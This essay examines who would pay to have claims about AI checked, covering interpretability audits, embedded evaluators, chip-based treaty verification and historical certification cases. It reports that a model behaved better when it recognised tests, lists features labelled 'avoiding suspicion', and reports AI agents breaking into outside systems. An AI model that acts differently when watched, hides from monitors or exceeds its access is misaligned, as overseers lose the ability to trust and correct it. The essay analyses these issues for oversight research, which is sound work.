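More recent work suggests that researchers gave up on neurons too early. Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* estimates that in the open model Qwen3-32B, about 90 percent of neurons have one main job, another 7 percent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 percent remain unexplained. The estimate counts a neuron's positive and negative activations separately. In 2023, a project Cammarata had started at OpenAI could interpret only about 1.7 percent of neurons, even by its most generous measure. Cammarata credits the change to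 newer models and better tools, and warns that the 90 percent figure depends on what counts as a single job.

Cammarata works for Goodfire, a company that sells interpretability, so the estimate needs support from elsewhere. Some comes from Anthropic, in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026). Shone and Dunlap studied what a neuron adds to a model's output as well as what activates it. One neuron, for instance, responds to unrelated questions about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel, but in both cases it makes the model more likely to say "John". A neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 percent or fewer of the cases they sampled. Anthropic has invested in Goodfire, so this support is not entirely independent. However, *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu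 and colleagues, 2026) had also found that neurons compare well with sparse autoencoders for tracing how a model produces an answer.

In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (2026), a companion to Cammarata's essay, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues tested whether short descriptions of neurons are accurate enough to make predictions. A judge given only a neuron's description was 95 percent accurate at distinguishing passages that activate the neuron from random text. Switching off the weakest 92 percent of neuron activations in one model raised its prediction error by only 2.9 percent, so an auditor might be able to ignore most of a model's activity at any moment.

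Understanding individual neurons still falls short of an audit. In a model with a million neurons, each counted twice, an unexplained 2 to 4 percent amounts to 40,000 to 80,000 items, and a dangerous behaviour could also depend on how several well-understood neurons combine. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, came closer to what a customer would want. Neurons helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in models that had received extra training, though they usually detected harmful text less well than trained classifiers. Shone and Dunlap also found that most of the methods they examined for making a model forget hazardous knowledge seem to hide it instead, so someone who tested only the model's answers could easily have concluded that the knowledge was gone.

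### A lead or a guarantee

Methods like these might be useful to a developer long before anyone could sell a guarantee. Suppose, for illustration, that 20 of every 1,000 models have a hidden objective, and that an audit detects 60 percent of those objectives and raises a false alarm on 5 percent of harmless models.

| | Audit raises an alarm | Audit finds nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden objective | 12 | 8 |
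| No hidden objective | 49 | 931 |

An alarm is right in 12 of 61 cases, or about 20 percent. A developer's engineers would still find an alarm well worth following up, because they can search the training data or switch off the suspect neurons. The audit is much less useful to a hospital that wants to know whether the model is safe, because finding nothing only lowers the chance of a hidden objective from 2 percent to about 0.9 percent.

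The hospital also could not know whether the 60 percent figure was right. Auditors can measure their success only on planted behaviours, and in *AuditBench* the success rate depended on how the behaviours were planted. A hidden objective that arose by accident in ordinary training might be easier or harder to find. If the methods were moderately accurate, but it was uncertain how accurate, AI companies would therefore use them heavily in-house and few audits would be for sale.

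Developers do use interpretability audits, and they report some of the results in the system cards they publish with new models. When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, it saw no misaligned behaviour. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind explains that the model had become much better at recognising tests. Anthropic's researchers then suppressed activations linked to that recognition, and the model misbehaved more often, so its perfect score was partly due to recognising that it was being tested.

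*White-Box Interpretability*, a digest of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, lists features that Anthropic found with a sparse autoencoder, including ones labelled "strategic manipulation" and "avoiding suspicion". So Anthropic kept using autoencoders after DeepMind had turned to other methods. A label is only an interpretation, so an examiner has to check that the feature affects what the model does.

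Before it released Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic used a newer method, described in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026). The method trains two copies of a model together. One turns activations into a written description, and the other tries to reconstruct the activations from the description alone. If the reconstruction is accurate, the description must have carried much of the information in the activations. The descriptions suggested that Opus 4.6 sometimes treated a situation as a test without saying so, and other methods supported that reading.

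On an auditing benchmark, agents with these descriptions did better than agents without them, and some succeeded without seeing the training data. This partly answers the doubt about the 2025 experiment. But *The pragmatic interpretability trap* objects that the copy writing the descriptions can describe thoughts that were never there, and that nobody can trace which activations led to which words. This objection is serious for an auditor whose report is the final product, but less so for a developer who can run another experiment.

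Developers may soon need interpretability methods more. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so reading that reasoning is becoming a less dependable way to monitor models. Anthropic's interpretability team, which used to aim for a complete understanding of neural networks, now prioritizes work that could improve safety within about 18 months, such as monitoring activations and investigating incidents.

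### Who could order an audit?

Outsiders rarely have the access that Anthropic's own team has. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that outsiders often saw only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Apollo says tests on a finished model could not have caught this, because the problem arose much earlier in development.

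Lack of permission explains only part of the scarcity, because outsiders can study open-weight models without it, and they do so in depth. Cammarata's estimate comes from an open-weight model, and the research institute Ai2 describes how Goodfire used Ai2's fully open models and training data to trace unwanted behaviour to individual training examples and try out repairs. But these were research projects, not audits that a user of the model had ordered.

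If a hospital ordered an audit of an open model, every other user would benefit from the findings, and a new version could make the report obsolete within months. The developer of a closed model is an auditor's best potential customer because it has the money, the access and the most use for an alarm that is right one time in five. But it is also the auditor's main competitor, since it can hire its own interpretability researchers.

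### If it worked, engineers would use it

Some critics judged interpretability by whether engineers used it, not by whether anyone sold it. Stephen Casper, then a doctoral student at MIT, did this in his 2023 12-post series, *The Engineer's Interpretability Sequence*. Interpretability had a role in almost every plan for making AI safe, but Casper saw a large gap between the research and its practical applications. If the research was supposed to help control very capable systems, he asked, shouldn't it already be producing more useful tools for real problems?

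This argument relies on engineers not using a tool, so it needs fewer premises than an argument that relies on nobody selling a service. An engineer at an AI company can use a good tool without charging anybody or founding a business. The engineer only has to know about it, be able to run it and care about the result. Free riding and externalities are therefore weaker explanations for why engineers ignore a tool than for why nobody sells a service. They can still matter, because a company that rewards engineers mainly for making models more capable may leave a good safety tool unused.

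In a 2023 interview with the podcast AXRP, Casper went beyond counting users and discussed a benchmark that plants Trojans, hidden triggers that make a network misbehave, to see whether interpretability tools can find them. Such a test measures usefulness directly instead of inferring it from whether engineers use the tools.

In *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, Charbel-Raphaël Segerie (2023) disputed most of the reasons people had given for expecting interpretability to make AI safer, including the hope of auditing models for deception. He argued that researchers mostly used interpretability to explain behaviour after the event, and that it had shown little ability to predict anything. He also thought conceptual advances were more urgent, and that successful interpretability could help developers build more powerful systems.

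Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, replied that this was the "wrong type of reasoning to do about novel scientific research", because breakthroughs open up possibilities that are hard to imagine beforehand. This is a fair warning against treating a young field's lack of results as final, but it applies equally to every young field, including those that will never produce anything.

*Against blanket arguments against interpretability* accepts that Segerie had three valid general reasons for doubt, but points out that a blanket critique has to show that interpretability would fail to improve safety noticeably in the vast majority of plausible futures. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* answers a milder view, that engineers should improve models now and leave deeper theories for later. It suggests that people who hold this view should hope somebody else is doing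 the research in the meantime. They are like a company that enters a market late and lets others fund the early discoveries.

Events since 2023 have supported parts of both sides' arguments. Later tests of sparse autoencoders suggest that Casper was right to doubt the tools of the time. But engineers at one leading developer now use interpretability before releasing models, so it is no longer true that it goes unused. Segerie was largely right that interpretability explains behaviour after the event, but developers have turned out to need such explanations because their models have caused incidents.

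Anthropic's use of these tools is not conclusive, since the company has promoted interpretability for years and employs people to find uses for it. In *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, Orgad, Barez and colleagues report growing concern within the field that much of its research has had no practical effect. They blame a lack of good criteria more than a lack of methods, and want researchers to judge interpretability by whether it leads to concrete decisions outside the field. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* warns that such tests favour work that beats simpler methods today over work that leads to understanding. That warning has some merit for basic research, but an audit customer is paying for a result and has good reason to ask whether a cheaper method would have found the same thing.

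### What Goodfire sells

Goodfire is the clearest test of whether anyone will pay for interpretability. Latent Space's *The First Mechanistic Interpretability Frontier Lab* (2026) reports that Goodfire raised $150 million at a valuation of $1.25 billion. The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* reports that OpenAI later considered buying it for more than $5 billion. Over the summer, OpenAI's staff had struggled to understand how its AI had caused security breaches inside and outside the company. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, spoke with Goodfire several times. Mowshowitz relays a report that Goodfire declined because it thought it could be more valuable in other ways.

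These sums reflect what investors and one possible buyer expected, not what customers have paid. They also don't show which use of interpretability is valuable. In Sequoia Capital's *Mapping the Mind of a Neural Net*, Goodfire's chief executive, Eric Ho, talks about understanding, auditing and editing models. The projects Goodfire lists include finding personal data in text for the Japanese internet company Rakuten, reducing false statements by language models, and identifying a new class of biological markers for Alzheimer's disease. A customer can check these results much more easily than the result of an audit.

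| Use | How a customer can tell whether it worked |
|---|---|
| Finding personal data | Compare the results with examples that people have labelled |
| Discovering a disease marker | Look for the marker in new patients |
| Repairing a model's behaviour | Change the training and see whether the behaviour stops |
| Showing that a model has no hidden objective | No direct check, because a missed objective and a harmless model both give a clean report |

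Success in discovery is therefore limited evidence about audits. Suppose a method has a 30 percent chance of finding any particular mechanism in a model. A biology company might need only one of ten useful mechanisms, and if the chances are independent, it will find at least one with probability 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or 97 percent. An auditor who has to find the one dangerous mechanism will succeed only 30 percent of the time. If the method improved to 80 percent, the auditor's chance of success would rise by 50 percentage points, but the company's would rise by less than 3.

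A very poor method, with only a 1 percent chance of finding each mechanism, would find nothing for the biology company about 90 percent of the time, and the company would probably not return. Repeat customers for scientific discovery are thus good evidence that a method finds something real, but they don't show whether it is good enough for an audit. Still, selling the method for other uses pays for tools and trains researchers that an auditor would need.

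Goodfire's work at OpenAI is closer to an audit. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* presents the outside assessments as independent. But Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI's description of Goodfire's part, which gives the main objective as "training run monitoring, debugging, and alignment" and the main audience as OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's role looks a lot like contract work. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) says the programme as a whole appears much more restrictive than the access Altman had promised.

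The arrangement shows that a developer with its own researchers can still want outside help with interpretability. It is weaker evidence about whether anyone would rely on a clean report, because OpenAI's researchers can investigate whatever Goodfire finds and do not need a guarantee. Goodfire plans to publish findings as the work proceeds. If these include how often its methods caught problems that OpenAI's other tests missed, and how often the methods raised false alarms, the findings will be better evidence about audits than Goodfire's valuation.

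## Who would pay to have claims about AI checked?

Unlike OpenAI, most people who depend on AI cannot examine a model's inner workings, so they need someone else to check developers' claims. A business buying an AI product wants to know whether it is reliable. The public, or a regulator acting for it, wants to know whether a developer keeps its safety promises. Companies or governments that have agreed to limit their AI work want to know whether the others are cheating.

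Businesses that buy AI look most like ordinary customers. Large companies have long asked their software suppliers for an accountant's report on security, and suppliers pay for these reports because they would lose sales without them. Auditors now certify AI companies under an international standard published in 2023, and Anthropic obtained a certificate in January 2025. But the standard covers how a company organises its work on AI risks, so a certificate is little evidence of how a particular model behaves.

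Regulators influence how much checking buyers demand. For fifteen years, guidance from American regulators shaped how large banks checked their statistical models. In April 2026, the regulators replaced it with guidance that leaves out generative AI and AI agents as "novel and rapidly evolving", according to the newsletter *The Diligence Wall*. Banks still have their own reasons to test AI agents, but for now, bank examiners won't create customers for AI checks.

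A rule can also create fewer customers than its wording suggests. Since July 2023, New York City has required employers that use certain automated hiring tools to have an independent auditor check the tools for bias, and to publish a summary of the audit. Researchers checked the websites of 391 employers and found only 18 audit reports. Employers decide whether the law covers their software, so the researchers could not tell whether employers without a report were breaking the law or had concluded that it did not apply to them.

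### What an audit of a developer would cover

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) contains the fullest proposal for checking developers. It defines "frontier" AI as AI no more than a year behind the best. An auditor would verify a developer's claims about safety and security, and judge its systems and practices against outside standards. Both tasks require "deep, secure access to non-public information". The audit would cover deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by the AI, theft of models or data, and social harms such as addiction to AI.

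The auditor would examine the whole company and not just its products. Suppose a developer claims that its monitoring covers every internal use of a new model. Nobody could check that by testing the model. An auditor would need to see records of where the model runs and talk to the people who run it.

Audits also differ in how much they take on trust, so the proposal defines four AI Assurance Levels.

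| Level | What the audit offers | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Conclusions mostly about particular systems, relying heavily on what the company provides | The best of current practice, recommended for all frontier developers |
| 2 | More inside information, less reliance on the company's word, and a view of risks across the company | A near-term goal for the leading developers |
| 3 | Fewer assumptions and more direct checking | Not yet feasible |
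| 4 | Enough confidence to rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

A result at any level could become misleading within days or weeks, because developers keep changing their models. Brundage and colleagues therefore want every result to come with a list of the assumptions it depends on, and to expire when one of them stops being true.

They attribute the shortage of such audits partly to developers' control over access. A developer usually grants access under a private contract and can influence when an assessment happens, what it covers and what the assessor publishes. They also see a risk of adverse selection. If customers cannot tell a careful developer from a careless one, the careless one can make the same claims at lower cost. A credible audit would let the careful developer prove the difference, but if only careful developers pay for audits, the expense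 puts them at a further disadvantage.

Several groups could supply the missing demand. Insurers could ask for audits before offering cover, and investors could ask for them before investing. Governments could make audits a condition of their contracts, particularly in health and defence. A company that uses AI might also want an audited supplier, because the audit would help the company show it had taken reasonable care if it were later sued for negligence.

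Most of these customers would pay to learn about losses they might bear, not about harm to outsiders. Governments are the main exception, because they can pay for checks on outsiders' behalf.

The proposal's 48 authors include people from METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which would be obvious candidates to carry out the audits, and this is a reason for caution about the case for more of them. But the authors also concede that nobody can yet perform the two most thorough kinds of audit, which counts in their favor because it doesn't help sell audits.

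### The evaluators who moved in

Developers have let outsiders test unreleased models for several years, and OpenAI says it has supported such testing since GPT-4. Before 2026, some people at the developers doubted that any outsider could do a full audit, while people at METR thought the bigger obstacle was the developers' reluctance to give access. METR started quickly at Anthropic this autumn, which supports METR's explanation.

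Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that publishing some safety evidence would help criminals or competitors. Evaluators are supposed to see that evidence and tell the public what it implies. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the METR team works in Anthropic's offices and that Anthropic cannot veto the team's findings. OpenAI gave its assessors narrower access, on terms that differ between assessors, as Transluce and Mowshowitz describe.

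| Evaluators | What they can see | What the developer can keep out of the public report |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Internal tools, with access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors | Material in agreed sensitive categories, with Anthropic deciding what belongs in them |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Selected models, training data and monitoring systems, and some of the researchers | Confidential information, but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable |
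| Transluce at OpenAI | A handful of models, selected safety tests and records of past tests | Non-public information, and all results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |

OpenAI can also ask its assessors to delay publication. Apollo's team cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or the team can establish it independently, but Apollo can tell the public when OpenAI refuses to confirm something. Transluce can also report which access requests OpenAI turned down, and its full findings go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce says its pilot does not provide the employee-level access that Altman had promised evaluators.

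METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic could redact any non-public information from the report, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping rival developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions and describe in general terms what had been removed. Readers therefore have to trust METR's reading of evidence that, by its own account, often had several plausible interpretations. If METR is independent, that is still better than having to trust Anthropic's reading.

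An evaluator's independence depends partly on who pays. Transluce accepts no payment from OpenAI for its pilot, although OpenAI covers the computing costs. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic and the consulting company Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in the capacity to evaluate AI from inside developers. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that Anthropic will pay for the work directly while arguing that the money should come from a common pool or a government. Neither source of funding exists yet.

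Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, so the two companies have other business to protect. Under Anthropic's own criteria, an evaluator should not own shares in the company it evaluates or depend on it financially. Accenture is big enough to survive without Anthropic, but the people assigned to this work may feel less independent. Anthropic plans to propose by 15 December how governments could support and fund evaluators.

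Two of the best-known AI laws do not require a full outside audit. California's law on frontier AI, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to disclose how much outsiders took part in assessing catastrophic risks. The European Union's AI Act allows the European Commission to evaluate the most capable models itself and to hire independent experts to do so, which means a regulator could become a customer. A voluntary European code also commits developers who sign it to use outside evaluators in many cases. It excuses those who search and cannot find a qualified one, so a shortage of evaluators also reduces the number of buyers.

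### Checking an agreement between rivals

If two governments agreed to require an inspection whenever anyone trained a model with more than a certain amount of computing, each would need to know that the other was complying. Most proposals for checking such an agreement focus on chips because they are harder to hide than software, which can cross a border unnoticed. Training an advanced model takes many thousands of specialised chips, which few companies can make and which use a great deal of electricity.

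An inspector could find out roughly where a chip is by sending it a message and timing the reply. Nothing travels faster than light, which covers about 300,000 kilometres a second. If the reply takes t seconds, the chip's distance d in kilometres must satisfy:

d ≤ 300,000 × t/2

A reply within 10 milliseconds shows that the chip is no more than 1,500 kilometres away. A slow reply reveals little, because anyone can delay a message. The check can prove that a chip is somewhere permitted but not that it is somewhere forbidden, so an agreement would have to treat a missing proof as a possible violation. The inspector also has to know that the reply came from the right chip. The chip can sign its reply with a secret key stored inside it, but this fails if somebody extracts the key and puts it in another device.

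The size of a training run is easy to calculate from the chips it uses. Working at 40 percent of capacity, 100,000 chips that can each perform 10¹⁵ operations a second reach 10²⁶ operations in about 29 days. Inspectors therefore have to find out what large groups of chips were doing for weeks at a time. In a 2023 paper, *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?*, the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips occasionally save a record of the numbers they are working on. The owner would keep a history of each training run, and inspectors would check a sample of the chips' records against it. They could also repeat a short part of the training to see if the result matches the history.

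Even a small sample would very likely catch a large violation. If inspectors check one chip in every 1,000, the probability that they miss all 5,000 chips in a forbidden run is 0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.7 percent. But this works only for chips that inspectors know about, so it would not catch a run on chips in a secret building.

In a 2025 paper, *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Mauricio Baker and colleagues tried to reduce dependence on any one method. They described six layers of checking, including security features inside chips, separate devices that monitor chips from outside, and ways for whistleblowers to report violations, so that anyone cheating would have to defeat several layers at once. They also warned that many of the necessary technologies did not yet exist or had not been seriously tested against attack.

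A company that developed all six layers would have nobody to sell them to. Governments have no agreement to prove compliance with yet, and a government that bought the equipment on its own would learn nothing about its rivals. But governments may also refuse to sign an agreement they cannot check. The lack of a seller is therefore almost no evidence about whether verification would be worth having once there was a treaty.

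States can break this circle because they can pay for research that has no customer. The United States began Project Vela, a programme to detect nuclear explosions, in 1959, four years before the treaty that banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water.

A proposed rule may be enough to attract a provider when the check also has a commercial use. In May 2025, American legislators introduced the Chip Security Act, which would require exported advanced AI chips to have a way to verify their location, mainly to stop smuggling to China. By December, Reuters had reported that Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, had built software that could estimate a chip's location from the delay when it communicates with Nvidia's servers. Nvidia offered the software as an option for customers who want to monitor their own chips, so the bill may not have been the only reason for building it. The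 software also falls well short of a check that a hostile government could not disable.

### No buyer yet, or no method yet?

Asking what a very rich customer could buy tomorrow is one way to separate a lack of demand from a lack of technique. Anything that customer could not get must be missing for a reason other than money.

| Claim to be checked | What exists | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
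| A developer follows its own safety procedures | Evaluators who can read records and question staff | Wider access and agreed standards |
| A known chip is in a permitted region | Timing checks | Hardware that protects its keys even from a government |
| A known data centre has not trained a forbidden model | Designs and small experiments | A way to show that records are complete without revealing the owner's secrets |
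| Nobody has a secret data centre | Satellite images, power use, sales records and whistleblowers | A reliable way to find small or well-hidden sites |
| A model will not try to escape human control | Tests and studies of its internal workings | An accepted method of measuring the danger |

The main obstacles to checking the claim about safety procedures are a lack of customers and permission. Checking the claim about escaping control has to wait for better science. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), the AI risk researcher Ajeya Cotra argues that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature. Companies seldom make precise safety claims that somebody could prove or disprove. It is also hard to know whether a model that does well on a test of its behaviour has merely learned in training to pass such tests.

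Evaluators have begun to deal with the vagueness. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that developers state their safety claims and that evaluators try to verify or falsify each one. Apollo's pilot at OpenAI does this on a small scale. For example, Apollo's team will investigate whether training rewarded models for undermining the controls on them, and whether OpenAI could detect the reasoning of a model that tried to do so. A precise claim lets an evaluator report what remains uncertain, but it does not supply the missing method. A developer that cannot prove an important claim may also prefer not to make it.

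A law requiring every developer to obtain proof of safety would therefore create many customers for something nobody knows how to provide. Sellers would probably appear anyway, and the history of certification in other fields gives some idea of what they might sell.

### The seal on untrustworthy websites

In the 2000s, websites could buy a seal showing that they met a certifier's standards for handling personal information. The economist Benjamin Edelman tested how reliable these seals were in *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications*. He compared a list of certified sites with ratings from SiteAdvisor, whose software visited websites, downloaded their programs and submitted email addresses to see which sites sent spam. The comparison covered more than 500,000 sites.

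SiteAdvisor rated 5.4 percent of the sites certified by TRUSTe, the best-known certifier, as untrustworthy, compared with 2.5 percent of other sites. Visitors therefore had reason to trust a site less if it carried the seal.

An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose there are 900 honest sites and 100 dishonest ones, and the certifier accepts everyone who pays. Honest sites already have customers' trust, so only 10 percent buy a seal. Dishonest sites need the seal more, and 25 percent buy one. Then 90 honest and 25 dishonest sites have seals, so 22 percent of certified sites are dishonest, compared with 8 percent of uncertified sites. If the certifier instead turned away four out of five dishonest applicants, only 5 percent of certified sites would be dishonest, and customers would have reason to look for the seal.

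Edelman's data fit this explanation. Sites with a rival seal from the Better Business Bureau, which checked applicants more thoroughly, were slightly more trustworthy than average. However, SiteAdvisor measured spam and unwanted software, while TRUSTe had mainly promised to check privacy policies, so some TRUSTe customers may have met its standards and still been untrustworthy. That defence is less persuasive because in 2014 TRUSTe settled Federal Trade Commission charges that it had failed to carry out promised annual reviews in more than 1,000 cases.

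TRUSTe had paying customers for years, so a certifier's commercial success is weak evidence that its checks are good. To judge an AI certifier, we need to know how often it refuses a certificate and whether the companies it refuses can get one elsewhere.

### Auditors who reported what they found

The Indian state of Gujarat has required many polluting factories to hire an outside auditor since 1996. The factories chose and paid their auditors. In a two-year experiment with 473 factories, published in 2013, Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan compared this system with a reformed one.

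Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7 percent of factories broke the limit on airborne particles, but independent teams sent by the researchers to take the same measurements found that 59 percent did. Auditors tended to report readings just below the limit, as if they had decided beforehand that the factory would pass.

The researchers randomly assigned half the factories to the reformed system. Under this system, they chose each factory's auditor at random and paid a fixed fee from a central pool. They also sent engineers to repeat some of the auditors' measurements, and in the second year they paid auditors more for accurate reports. Auditors under the new system were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a factory was within the limits. Auditors who worked under both systems at the same time also reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement did not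 come just from hiring better people. Factories under the new system then cut their pollution, especially the heaviest polluters.

The researchers introduced the changes together, so they could not say exactly how much each contributed. The result still shows that the same sellers can provide a nearly worthless service or a useful one, depending on who hires and checks them.

The new AI arrangements include only part of the Gujarat reform. Developers still choose their evaluators, and OpenAI must approve each member of Transluce's team. Refusing payment removes one source of pressure, but an evaluator can want continued access as much as an auditor in Gujarat wanted next year's fee. Transluce hopes for broader access in a second assessment early next year, and OpenAI will decide whether to grant it.

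A common fund, of the kind Anthropic favours, would be the easiest part to copy. Assigning evaluators at random would achieve little while only a few organisations can do the work. Repeating their measurements would be harder still. An engineer can check a chimney reading with a second instrument, but two teams that disagree about whether a model is deceptive have no agreed test to settle it. According to EconoTimes, Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face has made the related point that inconsistent methods make evaluators' results hard to compare, and that repeating a test may require access to the model's weights.

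### Accountants before the securities laws

Financial auditing is the best evidence that checking can become common without a law requiring it. Before the securities laws of 1933 and 1934, federal law did not generally require American companies that sold shares to the public to have their accounts audited. Yet Ross Watts and Jerold Zimmerman, in *Agency Problems, Auditing, and the Theory of the Firm* (1983), cited figures showing that independent accountants already audited 82 percent of companies on the New York Stock Exchange in 1926. They also traced audits back to English merchant guilds, long before there were professional accountants.

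They argue that owners and managers paid for audits because investors' distrust would otherwise have lost them more money. Suppose an owner is selling shares in a business worth $10 million. If investors expect dishonest managers to take 5 percent of the value, they will offer only $9.5 million. An audit that halves the expected loss raises the price by $250,000, so if it costs $50,000, the owner gains $200,000. Investors don't have to organise or contribute, because their lower offer already gives the owner a reason to buy the audit.

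AI developers have a reason to let someone check claims that affect the value of their shares. Investors in Anthropic, for example, would want to know whether a safety failure could make the company lose a major customer. This incentive is too weak when a failure could do more harm than the company could ever pay for, because its owners would not bear the rest of the loss.

Private demand also did not ensure that auditors checked the right things. In 1938, investigators discovered that the accounts of McKesson & Robbins, an American drug company with a leading auditor, included about $19 million of inventory and customers' debts that did not exist. Auditors then did not usually visit warehouses to count inventory or write to customers to confirm their debts. The profession made both checks standard in 1939.

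## Should a research funder read companies' lack of interest as a warning or an opening?

Some of the checks people want on AI, such as a reliable test of whether a model would try to escape human control, depend on research that nobody has finished. A charity or government deciding whether to fund this research will often notice that companies are not doing it. Some people count this against a proposal, as critics of interpretability did when they asked why engineers were not using it. Many charitable funders count it in a proposal's favour, because they expect an added contribution to achieve more on a neglected problem, meaning one that receives few resources.

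A simple model shows why a neglected field can appeal to a funder. Suppose that every doubling of a field's budget adds the same amount of value, so that value grows with the logarithm of spending. An extra $1 million multiplies a $2 million budget by 1.5 but a $200 million budget by only 1.005, so it adds about 81 times as much value in the smaller field (ln(1.5)/ln(1.005)). But the model assumes that the two fields are equally promising, and companies' lack of interest is a reason to doubt that.

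### What a grant changes

The two readings can both be right because they concern different parts of the same calculation. Let p be the chance that the research is good, V its value if it is, and u the chance that it would not happen without the grant. Then:

expected gain = p × V × u

Companies' lack of interest usually lowers p and raises u. The figures in the table are invented, and they assume that V is 1 and every grant costs the same.

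| Research | Chance it is good | Chance it would not happen otherwise | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies will do it regardless | 60% | 10% | 0.06 |
| Companies ignore it | 20% | 80% | 0.16 |
| Companies ignore it, and it is less promising | 7.5% | 80% | 0.06 |

The research that companies ignore is only a third as likely to be good as the research that interests them, but a grant for it is worth more than two and a half times as much. A grant for the research that interests companies would be worth more only if the ignored research's chance of being good fell below 7.5 percent.

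Bayes' rule shows when companies' lack of interest should push the chance that low. If an idea has a 30 percent chance of being good on its merits, the chance falls to 7.5 percent only if companies are more than five times as likely to ignore a bad idea as a good one, a likelihood ratio of about 0.19. If companies ignore 10 percent of good ideas and 95 percent of bad ones, the chance falls to 4 percent, and the funder should prefer the research that companies are already doing. If they ignore 90 percent of good ideas too, the chance is still 29 percent and the grant is worth 0.23.

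The 20 percent in the table already reflects companies' lack of interest, so a funder who marks the idea down again for that reason counts it twice. And u has to be the chance that the research would go undone *if it is good*, because companies that ignore an idea today may take it up as soon as it looks promising. If they would do so for half of the good ideas, u is 50 percent instead of 80, and the expected gain falls to 0.10.

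### Was training from human feedback worth the effort?

The best-documented dispute about this concerns reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, people compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict which answers they prefer, and the first model is trained further to produce answers that the second scores highly. Paul Christiano, a safety researcher, began writing about the idea in 2015 and worked on it at OpenAI from 2017. RLHF later helped turn language models into products such as ChatGPT.

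Critics said that safety researchers had spent years making AI more profitable, and that companies would have had to develop RLHF anyway to sell their models. They argued that safety researchers could have left RLHF to the companies and worked on problems it does not solve, such as a model learning to please its raters instead of doing what they want.

In *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, Christiano (2023) defended early work on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), though he agreed that somebody would have done it eventually. Before 2017, most of the machine-learning researchers he spoke to thought it was impractical to train AI on expensive human judgements, so they had little interest in what might go wrong afterwards. He argued that building the basic method early let people start on the harder problems and supplied components for more ambitious methods, such as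 having AI systems debate each other in front of a human judge.

His defence shows that the grant formula is too crude when research is certain to happen eventually. If a method is worth $10 million a year to later safety work and a grant brings it forward by two years, the grant is worth $20 million, even though u is zero.

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, the forum where the post appeared, replied that the work had done much more harm than Christiano thought. He also accused its defenders of inconsistency, because they said the work might not have happened without them when they described its benefits, but dismissed its harm by saying that it would have happened anyway. This is a good point. If research brings a benefit B and a harm H, and u is the chance that it wouldn't have happened without the grant, then the expected effect of the grant is u × (B − H), so a low u makes the grant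 matter less but can't make a harmful grant good.

Christiano answered that timing affects benefits and harms differently. RLHF had little commercial importance when he worked on it, so early work gave researchers a head start without speeding up products much.

The two men also tried to put numbers on the harm. Habryka guessed that ChatGPT's success had done as much for AI as an extra $10 billion of investment. Christiano found this unreasonable until he learned that Habryka was counting a total of $200 billion to $500 billion a year, of which $10 billion is 2 to 5 percent. But Christiano thought ChatGPT's release had brought very advanced AI forward by one to four weeks, while Habryka thought it was 8 to 16 weeks. Christiano's wild guess was that his own work at OpenAI had brought it forward by a few days.

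Christiano and Habryka also could not settle how much of ChatGPT's success was due to RLHF. Christiano thought a model trained to imitate good conversations would have done about as well. Habryka pointed to Microsoft's first Bing chatbot, which Microsoft had apparently built without RLHF. It behaved so badly that he considered it commercially unviable. That comparison is weak because nobody in the discussion knew for certain how Microsoft had trained the chatbot, and another reader thought the chatbot was poor even for a model trained by imitation.

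Habryka also recalled, while warning that he might be misremembering, that Christiano used to doubt that RLHF would matter much commercially, on the grounds that more people at companies would already have been working on it if it did. If Habryka's memory is right, Christiano, a safety researcher, used companies' lack of interest to reassure people that his work would not speed up AI. ChatGPT is at least some evidence that the reassurance was wrong.

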